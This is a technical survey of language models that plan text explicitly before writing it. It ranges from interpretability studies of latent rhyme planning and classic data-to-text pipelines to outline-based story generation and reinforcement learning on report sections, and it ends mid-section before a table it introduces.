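# Language models that make sentence- and paragraph-level plans explicit

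## What an explicit plan is, and how models write without one

A language model is a neural network that produces text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The standard kind has no separate step for deciding what a paragraph will be about. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the text ends. Some researchers have built systems that first produce an explicit plan, a separate unit that comes before the text it governs and states or encodes what that text will contain. The plan might be an outline in English, a symbol from a learned list, or a row of numbers representing a whole sentence. Researchers hope that planning ahead will make long texts more coherent, and that a readable plan will let people see what the model is going to write before the words appear.

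Suppose someone asks for a five-paragraph report on a flood in a small town. The paragraphs cover, in order, the cause (a week of rain and a blocked culvert), the damage, the rescue, the cost and the outlook. They depend on one another, since the fourth paragraph has to price the damage listed in the second, and the fifth should return to the culvert. A reporter would probably jot down the five topics before starting. A standard language model can write the same report without jotting down anything, and it is not obvious what, if anything, serves as its plan.

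### Next-token prediction and hidden states

The standard model treats the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities, which Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, write as

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss

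$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

which is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that in fact came next.

Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so a good enough next-token predictor could write a perfectly organised flood report. The doubts concern training, where the network receives the true preceding tokens at every position, even where it would have predicted different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When a training text reaches "Repairs will cost", its human author has already decided to turn from the rescue to the cost, and the network only has to continue. Wyatt and colleagues cite path-finding tasks on which models reached 100% accuracy in training but failed completely at test time, because they had learned to exploit the revealed tokens. They also blame next-token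 prediction for drift in long documents, though their evidence for this comes largely from models of 2024 and earlier.

The network processes each token through a stack of layers before predicting the next one. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) write $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for the hidden state, the vector the network computes at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. In large models, $d$ reaches several thousand. Attention lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones. A standard model can therefore reach the rescue paragraph at the right point in two ways. Its hidden states may carry information about the rescue before the paragraph begins, or the network may work out afresh at each token what should follow from the text so far.

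### Evidence of plans inside hidden states

Rhyme can be used to test whether a model plans ahead, because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found features (patterns in the hidden states that match a concept) for "rabbit" before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end. When they subtracted the "rabbit" part of the hidden states, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

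Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. To count as a plan, a representation must cause the model both to write a particular later word and to choose preceding words that lead up to it. Their simplest case is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. In the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3, features for "accountant" raise the probability of "an". Setting those features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped on examples it had failed. Versions below two billion parameters always chose "a". The same family did less well on couplets. Injecting a new rhyme at the end of the first line changed the final word in about 40% of cases for the larger models, but the words in between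 made the new rhyme no easier to predict.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a conclusion more favorable to planning. They averaged the hidden states for lines ending in one rhyme and subtracted the average for another. Adding the difference at a single token shifted the final rhyme in every model. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line did make that ending more likely. The two studies disagree on this point, and they use different scoring.

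The position of the intervention also matters. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break that follows they could strongly steer only two sizes of Google's Gemma. The last word sets the rhyme, so an edit there may change the sound the model has to match without affecting any plan. Ma and Rui's results fit this reading. In the largest models of three families, they could decode the coming rhyme word at the line break. Yet when they replaced the hidden state there with one from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B barely reacted, because they kept using the last word of the first line. A small model may rhyme without a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B finished the carrot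 couplet with "a crunchy habit" and that its features for "habit" had no effect until the final token. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised.

A rhyme requires planning only one word, but the flood report needs plans for whole paragraphs. Researchers looking for longer-range plans started with individual tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single hidden state encodes tokens beyond the next one, and predicted two or three tokens ahead with some accuracy. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used hidden states at the prompt to predict the length of a whole response and character choices in stories. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) copied the hidden states at a paragraph break into an otherwise empty prompt and let Llama-3.2-3B continue from there. On a similarity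 scale where 1 is a perfect match, the generated text scored 0.43 against the real next paragraph. Text generated from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and text generated from a prompt containing the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50.

In Gemma-2-9B, text recovered from hidden states just before a paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the coming topic, against 0.48 at the break itself. If the same holds for the flood report, little about the rescue can be recovered while the model is still describing damage. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole response from the start of generation in the smaller Llama model. They got the general subject at least roughly right 61% of the time, but even minimal detail only 24% of the time.

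Some of this apparent foresight is no better than what a reader could predict from the text so far. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and labelled each event by whether it changed a character, a relationship or the story's world. The models' hidden states predicted the type of at least the next four events better than base rates did. But predictors given only the story so far did about as well from the second event onward, and hidden states were significantly better only for the next event. Overall, ordinary models do hold plans, but mostly short ones and not on every task. Signs of planning tend to be stronger in larger models, and apart from the work on Claude, these experiments used models of at most 70 billion parameters, so they may well understate how much the largest current models plan.

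### Why a hidden plan is hard to read

A hidden state is thousands of unlabelled numbers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in one part of the network describe its computations about as sparsely as the specially trained features that researchers had turned to instead. This weakens the usual explanation for why hidden states are hard to read, which is that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an observer does not know in advance which layer and position hold the plan, and decoding something does not show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, could easily predict its later outputs, though the task needs no planning. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that tracing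 what a model actually uses takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words.

A newer method translates hidden states into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. For Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the carrot line, the description repeatedly mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed every mention of the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited description back into a hidden state and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time. The original description also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the method generates hundreds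 of tokens per hidden state, too many to cover a long transcript token by token. Because the descriptions are translations made after the fact, they need checking against other evidence.

### Four choices that define an explicit plan

Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output, as when a chatbot lays out its steps before answering. This report uses a slightly wider definition, because some of the systems it covers pass a plan from one component to another without showing it to the user. Here, a plan is explicit if an engineer can locate it, copy it or replace it, even if it isn't readable.

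Plans differ first in their span, which can be the whole flood report, a paragraph, a sentence or just a few tokens. A plan for the whole report can specify that the rescue comes before the cost, but it leaves nearly all the wording open. A plan for the next few tokens is close to being the wording itself, and it cannot by itself keep five paragraphs in order.

A plan can take the form of words, a discrete code or a continuous vector. A textual plan for the third paragraph might read "rescue: boats, school gym as shelter". A discrete code might be entry 412 in a learned list, and someone has to infer its meaning from the passages that follow it. A continuous plan might be a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, which can hold much more detail but needs a decoder to be readable.

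People can write the plans used in training, or a program can extract them from finished texts, for instance by summarising each paragraph of a thousand flood reports. Some systems need no training and simply prompt a model for an outline. Others learn the plan together with the text, so the plan takes whatever form lowers the training loss. This approach needs no labels, but it doesn't encourage the model to plan in categories a person would recognise. For example, a learned code might track sentence length instead of whether a passage describes a rescue.

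The fourth choice, and probably the most important for inspection, is whether the text can bypass the plan. In most systems, the component that writes the text sees the request and the earlier paragraphs as well as the plan, so it can write a decent rescue paragraph while ignoring the plan. A designer can prevent this with a bottleneck, a layer or message through which all information about the plan must pass. Even then, a plan labelled "rescue" may carry information that its label doesn't describe (leakage), and only experiments can establish plan faithfulness, meaning that the plan both matches the text and causes it to be as it is.

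### Embeddings, diffusion, codebooks and sparse autoencoders

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length vector that represents a whole sentence. Sentences with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. An autoencoder has an encoder $E$ that turns an input $x$ into a compact vector $z = E(x)$ and a decoder $D$ that tries to recover the input from $z$. Training lowers a reconstruction loss, which is the squared error $\|x - D(E(x))\|^2$ if the input is a vector, or the next-token loss on the original sentence if it is text. An embedding with such a decoder can serve as a plan, because the decoder can turn a predicted vector into text. SONAR, an autoencoder for text, uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. When Pochinkov and colleagues used it to encode and decode paragraphs, the decoded paragraphs scored 0.94 for similarity to the originals.

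Diffusion is a way of generating such vectors. During training, a program mixes a clean vector $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\, z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_s$ shrinks toward zero as the noise level $s$ rises, and a network learns to recover $z$ from $z_s$. To generate, the system starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps. The whole vector stays open to revision until the last step, whereas a token stays put once the model has written it. Diffusion also copes with open choices. If either the rescue or the cost could come next, a network trained to output one best guess under squared error drifts toward the average of the two, which may decode into neither. A diffusion model can sample one or the other.

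A codebook is a finite set of learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. Vector quantization replaces a vector $z$ with its nearest entry, the one whose index is

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - e_j\|$$

and that index can serve as a discrete plan code. The limit on content is easy to calculate: one code from a book of 1,024 entries carries at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. That is plenty to tell rescue from cost and far too little to record who was rescued, from which street and by whom. A system that needs more detail must use several codes or a larger book.

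A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero on any given input:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping few features active. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. For example, they might label a feature "rescue" if it responds to boats, sirens and stranded families. The label is an interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the set of features can have gaps that are hard to foresee.

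### Measuring coherence

Coherence is how well the sentences of a long text fit together. The most direct way to measure it is to have people read and rate whole texts, but this is slow and raters often disagree. A trained scorer is faster. One common method trains a classifier to tell original documents from copies with their sentences shuffled. The classifier becomes good at detecting ordering errors, such as an outlook placed before the cause, but may miss two figures that conflict. Most recent studies use another language model to score texts against a written rubric. Pochinkov and colleagues, for example, used one to score coherence, subject and detail. These judges can give higher scores to long or polished text, so their scores are most informative when the systems being compared write at similar length and people have checked a sample.

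Papers on language models report perplexity more often than any other figure. It is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the training loss computed on text that the model did not see in training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The test text is normally written by people, who have already planned it, so perplexity does not test whether the model could put five paragraphs in order by itself.

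Averaging the loss over tokens also hides global mistakes. Suppose a 600-token flood report says that forty houses were ruined in its second paragraph, but four hundred in its fourth. If a model gave the right number a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.005, the error adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the summed loss, or under 0.008 per token. Perplexity rises by less than 1%, and slightly better predictions of commas and articles would offset the increase. Scoring a model's own output this way can even give better scores to bad writing, since a repeated sentence becomes easier to predict with each repetition.

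## The classic text-generation pipeline and its return in neural systems

Explicit plans are older than neural language models. In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers built systems that turned databases into English, a task called data-to-text generation. These systems worked in separate stages, one of which produced a plan that a person could print and check. Environment Canada began using the FoG system in 1992 to write weather reports in English and French, and Southwestern Bell adopted PlanDoc in 1996 to describe its engineers' network simulations, as Gardent recounts in *Pre-Neural NLG*.

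Reiter and Dale (1997), in *Building applied natural language generation systems*, divide text generation into six tasks. Content determination picks the facts, and discourse planning arranges them. Aggregation groups facts into sentences, lexicalization chooses words, and referring expression generation chooses between, for example, "October" and "it". Realization produces grammatical sentences. Reiter (1996) reports in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* that almost all applied systems performed these tasks in three steps: text planning, sentence planning and realization.

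### One weather table through every stage

Suppose the flood report opens with the month's weather, and the weather office supplies this table:

| Measure | October | Long-term average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature | 8.1 °C | 9.6 °C |
| Total rain | 142 mm | 80 mm |
| Days with rain | 12 | 12 |
| Longest run of rainy days | 7 (11th to 17th) | 4 |
| Mean wind speed | 14 km/h | 14 km/h |

A simple pipeline might produce the following outputs, one after another:

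| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Content selection | COOLER (October, 1.5 °C); WETTER (October, 62 mm); RAINY-DAYS (October, 12, normal); RAIN-SPELL (October, 11–17) |
| Document structuring | Main point: COOLER, WETTER. Elaboration: RAIN-SPELL, with RAINY-DAYS as a concession |
| Aggregation | Sentence 1: COOLER + WETTER. Sentence 2: RAINY-DAYS + RAIN-SPELL |
| Word choice | 1: [October] BE cooler and wetter than average. 2: Although [October] HAVE the usual 12 rainy days, seven of [rainy days] COME in a row, from [11] to [17] |
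| Referring expressions | [October] becomes "October", then "it"; [rainy days] becomes "them" at its second mention |
| Surface realization | October was cooler and wetter than average. Although it had the usual 12 rainy days, seven of them came in a row, from the 11th to the 17th. |

Content selection drops the wind speed because it was normal, and calculates differences that the table doesn't state directly. It outputs a set of messages, which are small records that each hold one thing to say. Document structuring orders the messages and records how they relate. Aggregation, word choice and referring expressions make up sentence planning, which Reiter thought a system could mostly skip if stilted text was acceptable. Surface realization handles tense, agreement and punctuation.

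If the final text wrongly said that October was drier than average, a programmer could find the row where "wetter" became "drier" and correct the rule. Errors can't be traced and corrected this way in the hidden states of an ordinary language model. However, the pipeline runs in only one direction. Two facts might merge neatly if they were adjacent, but the sentence planner can't move them because the document plan has already fixed their order.

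### Schemas and Rhetorical Structure Theory

The document plan is the part of the pipeline closest to an outline. One way to produce it was to store common patterns of writing. *The TEXT System for Natural Language Generation* (McKeown, 1982) describes a program that answered questions about the structure of a US naval research database of vehicles and weapons. McKeown had studied how people write definitions and encoded the usual patterns as schemas. A text that follows the identification schema first places a thing in a general class. It then gives any number of descriptions, analogies or lists of parts, followed by at least one example or piece of evidence, and may end with further details.

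For the question "What is a ship?", TEXT first collected everything closely connected to ships in the database: the class above them, their subtypes and their attributes. It then chose the identification schema and filled its four slots: identification, evidence, attributive and particular illustration. The identification slot became "A ship is a water-going vehicle that travels on the surface." When several facts fitted a slot, the program preferred one about something the last sentence had introduced, then one about the current topic, then an earlier topic. A separate component put the chosen facts into English. Someone inspecting TEXT could therefore see which schema it had chosen and which slot each sentence filled.

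A schema has to exist before the program can use it. Mann and Thompson (1986), in *Rhetorical Structure Theory*, wanted a planner that could assemble new structures from smaller pieces. In their theory a text is a tree. Most links in the tree connect a nucleus, the more essential part, to a satellite that supports it through a named relation such as Evidence, Concession or Elaboration. Each relation has a four-part definition. For Evidence, the parts are:

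1. The reader may not already believe the nucleus.
2. The reader believes the satellite or will find it credible.
3. Understanding the satellite makes the reader believe the nucleus more.
4. The intended effect is that stronger belief.

A planner can use the definition in reverse. To convince readers that the council neglected the culvert, it searches for a fact that they will accept and that supports the claim, such as an engineer's warning from May, and attaches that fact as a satellite. In the general procedure Gardent describes, the program starts with one message and keeps attaching others until no messages are left or no relation fits. The finished plan includes the intended effect of each part of the text on the reader, which most outlines leave out.

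Mann and Thompson found that virtually all the short published texts they studied could be analysed this way, but they described their method for constructing texts as still rudimentary. Their planner had to predict such things as whether the reader would believe a statement, which requires a model of the reader as well as a database. Some links also need more than one label. In "Leaves had blocked the culvert since May. The street was bound to flood", the first sentence gives both the cause of the flood and the evidence for predicting it.

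Both approaches depended on knowledge that someone had to write down. McKeown could move TEXT to a new database without changing the definitions of its slots, but would have had to rewrite them for another kind of program, such as a tutoring system. Gardent notes that schemas are fast and fit the conventions of a genre well, but that the designer must foresee every possible structure. Duboue, in *Indirect Supervised Learning of Strategic Generation Logic*, adds that schemas suit descriptive texts organised by topic and require knowledge of how people communicate in each domain. Planners that reasoned from goals were more flexible in principle, but Reiter reports that some were not robust enough for practical use. A program that wrote good weather reports could not describe the flood rescue until someone supplied new messages, structures and vocabulary.

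### End-to-end generation and the basketball tables

Neural networks removed most of this work in the 2010s. An encoder turned the data into vectors, a decoder wrote the text word by word, and training on pairs of tables and texts set the weights of both. These systems had no messages, tree or sentence plan that a person could inspect. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) covers the field as these data-driven methods were spreading.

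This worked well on short descriptions, but Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) argued in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* that doing well on them was not enough to show that a system could write whole documents. They released RotoWire, a dataset that pairs statistics from professional basketball games with journalists' summaries. On average, a game has 628 records and its summary has about 337 words, so a system has to leave out most of the data and organise the rest.

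*Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018) restores the planning stage in a neural system. One network selects records from the table one at a time, and the resulting ordered list is the plan. For a game between Boston and Indiana, the plan might begin with the two teams and their scores, 105 and 99, and later include Isaiah Thomas's 23 points and five assists. A second network writes the summary from this list and can copy numbers from it. The RotoWire dataset contains no plans, so the researchers used an extraction program to find which records each human summary mentions and in what order. They trained the system on 3,398 summaries and tested it on 728.

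The same kind of program scored the results by extracting facts from each generated summary and comparing them with the table and the human summary. BLEU, in the last column below, measures how much a generated summary's word sequences overlap with those of the human summary, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Extracted facts that match the table | Facts from the human summary that it included | Similarity of order (0–100) | BLEU |
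|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, Wiseman and colleagues | 74.8% | 36.2% | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| With content plan, Puduppully and colleagues | 87.5% | 51.2% | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| Eight fixed template sentences | 99.9% | 58.2% | 14.9 | 8.5 |

The plan improved accuracy more than order. On development data, adding only the plan raised the share of correct facts from 75.1% to 84.9% and the order score from 15.0 to 15.8. A mechanism that estimates each record's importance given the other records produced most of the remaining gain in order.

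Puduppully and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare summaries of 30 games for coherence, meaning ease of reading and a natural order of facts. Each system's score is the percentage of times workers judged it better minus the percentage of times they judged it worse. The planning system scored −2.4, while the end-to-end system and the templates both scored −4.9. The improvement was statistically significant but small compared with the remaining gap to the human summaries, which scored 16.0.

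### Separating the plan from the wording

Other researchers worked with WebNLG, a dataset of shorter texts in which each input is a set of up to seven triples, such as *John, employer, IBM*. The text must express every triple and nothing else, so the system doesn't have to select content. *Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) uses ordinary code for the planning and a neural network only for the wording. The program lists every way to divide the facts among sentences, order them and choose a direction for each ("John works for IBM" or "IBM employs John"). Two facts about John allow 12 arrangements. The program scores each plan by multiplying probabilities estimated from the training texts, including how often writers reverse each relation and which relations tend to follow each other. A translation network then turns each sentence plan into English separately.

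Crowdworkers found the planned texts about as fluent as those of a strong end-to-end system, and the BLEU scores were similar, at 47.4 for the planned texts and 46.5 for the end-to-end texts. But the planned texts were more accurate, which the BLEU scores barely reflected. One of the researchers checked 440 facts by hand, without knowing which system had written which text, and found that the planned texts expressed 417 of them correctly and the end-to-end texts 360.

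In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the whole pipeline, using a trained network for most steps. One input has three facts about the football manager Massimo Drago. The pipeline is meant to put two clubs before his current job, split the facts into two sentences, pick a template with numbered gaps for the names, fill the gaps with names and "He", and inflect the verbs. The researchers built one pipeline from recurrent networks, which read input one token at a time, and another from transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They compared each with an end-to-end system of the same type.

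On subjects that had appeared in training, the end-to-end recurrent network had a slightly higher BLEU score than the recurrent pipeline, 57.2 against 55.8. On new subjects, both end-to-end systems fell to about 6, while the pipelines scored about 39. Given four facts about the Swedish singer Ace Wilder, the end-to-end transformer wrote about the birth and death of a test pilot. The pipelines correctly described Wilder as a songwriter born in Sweden but left out the other two facts.

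Human ratings were less one-sided. On new subjects, raters gave the recurrent pipeline 4.67 out of 7 for conveying the data, against 3.03 for the recurrent end-to-end model. The transformer pipeline scored 3.64 and the end-to-end transformer 3.81, which is not a significant difference. Besides the plan, the pipelines had the advantage of training on correct outputs for the intermediate steps and a simple rule that copied the names of unfamiliar people and places. The experiment supports dividing up the task, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having a plan.

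### Errors after a correct plan

Moryossef and colleagues' planner uses each input triple exactly once, so its plan cannot omit or invent a fact. This guarantee is the main argument for symbolic planning, but it does not cover the text that the neural network generates from the plan. In the hand-checked sample, 23 of the 440 facts were missing from the text or wrong in it, and the network had added three repeated or invented facts.

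The network mentioned every required person, place or thing for 98.9% of sentence plans on familiar subjects but only 66.7% on new ones, although the plans for new subjects were just as complete. When it mentioned everything, it almost always followed the planned order.

Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg (2019), in *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation*, therefore added a check. The network produces five candidate sentences, and the program prefers those whose names match the plan in the same order. If none matches, it tries another plan. They also built a learned planner, because the exhaustive one took an average of 250 seconds on seven facts. The new one takes 0.0025 seconds and still guarantees a complete plan. Their counts for the 440 facts were:

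| | End-to-end | Exhaustive planner | Exhaustive planner with check | Learned planner with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed correctly | 360 | 417 | 426 | 405 |
| Omitted | 41 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong relation | 39 | 17 | 14 | 30 |
| Repeated or invented | 29 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

With the exhaustive planner, the check eliminated omissions and additions but barely reduced wrong relations. A sample output from the earlier system, "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders," shows why. The sentence contains both names and would pass the check if the plan put the spacecraft first, but it has the relation backwards. The learned planner's 30 wrong relations are harder to explain, since its plans are also complete. Perhaps the arrangements it chose were harder for the network to put into words.

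Pipelines can also lose facts outside neural realization. Castro Ferreira and colleagues also built a pipeline that made the most frequent choice at each step. In the 75 cases they examined, it kept every fact through ordering and sentence division, but only 75% of its final texts contained all the facts because it skipped those it had no stored wording for. Pipelines that planned with neural networks began losing facts earlier. The recurrent one kept all the facts in 77% of cases after ordering, 73% after sentence division and 67% in the finished text. A hand-built grammar system kept them all in 91% of its texts.

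The basketball system shows the same limit in longer texts. Every entry in its plan points to a real record, and the text included over 93% of the planned facts. But up to 15% of the facts in the text were not in the plan. One sentence gives the Golden State Warriors a record of 10 wins and 2 losses, then also gives them Boston's record of 6 and 6. When Puduppully and colleagues supplied plans extracted from the human summaries, the order score rose from 18.6 to 78.5, but the share of facts that matched the table rose only from 87.5% to 89.2%. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes by the extraction program. Even so, better planning improved the choice and order of facts far more than their accuracy.

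Later work extended these plans. *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021) builds plans from entities and events, and covers baseball as well as basketball. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) has the model infer its plan in sequence, and tests this approach on German as well as English summaries. Wyatt and colleagues now count "plan-then-generate" among five families of alternatives to next-token prediction. In data-to-text systems, the input table fixes what is true, so a program can check both the plan and the text against it. Later systems that plan a story with an outline, or an essay with a list of questions and answers, often have no such table.

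## Outline first, then write: stories and reports

A system that writes stories or reports without a table of facts to work from has to decide what to say as well as how to order it. In most such systems, a model writes an outline, or sometimes a list of questions and answers, and then uses that plan to write the text.

### Splitting one prediction into two

Let $x$ be the request, $o$ the outline and $y$ the finished text. The probability that a model produces a particular outline and text is

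$$p(y, o \mid x) = p(o \mid x)\; p(y \mid o, x)$$

where $p(o \mid x)$ describes the outlining step and $p(y \mid o, x)$ the writing step. The equation holds for any model that produces both, so an outline doesn't make texts possible that were impossible before. It may make good ones easier to learn and to find. A network that has "4. Cost: repairs to the forty houses" in view should have little trouble opening the fourth paragraph of the flood report, provided it uses the outline.

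Training both steps requires examples that include an outline, which a program can extract from finished texts. Each flood report, with lines such as "2. Damage: forty houses, one bridge" extracted from it, then provides two training examples. In one, the model sees the request and learns to write the outline. In the other, it sees the request and the outline and learns to write the report. Training lowers the sum of the two losses:

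$$L = -\log p(o \mid x) - \log p(y \mid o, x)$$

An outline accurately extracted from a text fits that text. The teacher-forcing problem recurs at the level of paragraphs because, when the system is in use, the writing step receives an outline that the model generated, which may repeat a topic or call for a fact that the model can't supply.

Prompting requires no training. *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024) describes DOME, a system that gives a language model the user's request and a theory of novel writing, and asks for a rough outline. The model then expands the outline's five parts one at a time, using relevant passages from the story so far. Anyone can apply this method to a new model immediately, but the model's weights stay the same, so it never learns which of its outlines led to good stories.

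### Story generation from 2018 to 2022

In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used premises written by people as plans, so they didn't need to extract plans from the stories. They collected about 303,000 stories from a Reddit forum where users post premises, about 28 words long on average, and other users write stories based on them. One network learned to write a premise, and another learned to turn it into a story. Five judges compared each of 400 pairs of short generated stories and preferred to read the premise-first story 67% of the time.

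The network that wrote the competing stories had no premise to work from, but it also had a different design and half as many parameters, so the result combines the effects of the premise and the better network. The judges also gave only an overall preference, which is at best indirect evidence about coherence.

The same study found that networks trained in the ordinary way ignored the premise, because the preceding words are a much easier guide to the next word. Fan and colleagues therefore froze a trained network and trained a second one on top of it to learn what the first had missed. This raised people's accuracy at matching stories to their premises by 7%. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks, which had slightly more parameters in total, made no difference, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

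In *Plan-and-Write* (2019), Yao and colleagues planned a whole storyline before writing, and *ReelFramer* (2023) summarises the resulting stories as more diverse, coherent and on-topic. Yao and colleagues found that planning the whole story at once worked better than planning one sentence at a time. *MEGATRON-CNTRL* (2020) reports the opposite for a newer network of 124 million parameters, where sentence-by-sentence planning lowered the repetition score from 23.9 to 20.0. However, that system also retrieved outside facts for each planned keyword. Without them, the scores were 24.0 and 23.6, so the timing of the plan mattered little by itself.

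Larger models made it practical to prompt for much longer stories. *Re3* (2022) describes a system that used GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. For each new passage, the system assembled a prompt, then ranked alternative continuations and made small edits to remove contradictions with earlier passages.

*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) plans more of the story in advance than Re3 does, using a more detailed outline with several levels. It also adds a controller that steers each passage toward its part of the outline. Human judges rated DOC's stories higher than Re3's by 22.5 percentage points for plot coherence, 28.2 for relevance to the outline and 20.7 for interest. Since Re3 also plans, this is evidence that detailed, enforced outlines work better than looser ones. It doesn't show how either system would compare with the same model writing without an outline.

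### SuperWriter: learning from whole writing sessions

Finished texts show little of how their authors planned them, so *SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) generated the planning, drafting and revision from scratch. It used 4,000 writing requests from logs of real chatbot conversations in English and Chinese. For each request, GPT-4o was prompted to play several roles, whose discussion produced a plan with themes, paragraph contents and word counts. It then wrote notes before each paragraph, and checked and revised the draft. Each text took 30 to 40 model calls. The three stages produced 12,000 examples, which were used to train a 7-billion-parameter model to plan, write and refine in three separate steps.

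A second round of training taught the model which plans work. For each request it produced five plans, four drafts from each plan and three revisions of each draft, which makes 60 final texts. Another model, QwQ-32B, scored every text three times on six criteria suited to the request. The best sixth received a reward of +2, the next sixth +1, the middle third 0, and the last two sixths −1 and −2. If $r_{ijk}$ is the reward for revision $k$ of draft $j$ of plan $i$, the value of the plan is

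$$\hat r_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} r_{ijk}$$

or the average over the 12 texts that came from it. A method called direct preference optimization then made the best plan more probable relative to the two worst, and treated drafts and revisions in a similar way. The judge never scores the plan itself, so an impressive outline that leads to poor texts gets a low value.

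On WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing requests on which a trained judge marks texts out of ten, SuperWriter scored 8.51. The ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 7.43, and the far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55. Another 7-billion-parameter model scored 8.49 after training on texts selected with the benchmark's own judge, without SuperWriter's three stages. Selecting good examples therefore raised the score about as much as teaching the model to plan and revise, although the model trained on selected texts had an advantage because the same judge helped select those texts and later graded its output. Wu and colleagues also report that people preferred SuperWriter's texts to that model's. SuperWriter's planned word counts don't seem to have helped it meet length requirements, on which it scored 6.3 and the ordinary Qwen2.5 model scored 7.5.

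### Reinforcement learning on sections and outlines

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same input, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Long texts make this difficult because a single score covers thousands of tokens. If a flood report has an excellent rescue section and a muddled cost section, training on one score for the whole report makes both sections more likely or both less likely.

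Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, address this by scoring each section separately. They take the outline as given and train only the writing step. At section $k$, the model sees the request, the section's title and everything written so far, and produces eight candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates each candidate from 0 to 5 on whether it matches the outline, whether it fits the preceding text and whether it addresses the request. The reward $r_{i,k}$ for candidate $i$ is the average of the three ratings. Training then uses

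$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Candidates with a positive $A_{i,k}$ become more likely. Because all eight continue the same text, a weak earlier section doesn't count against any of them.

The training data consist of 6,163 synthetic research requests from 80 domains. Each request comes with an outline of three to six chapters. The table gives scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, which tests how well models write research reports. "Best of eight" means that the untrained model wrote eight versions and the rating model chose one.

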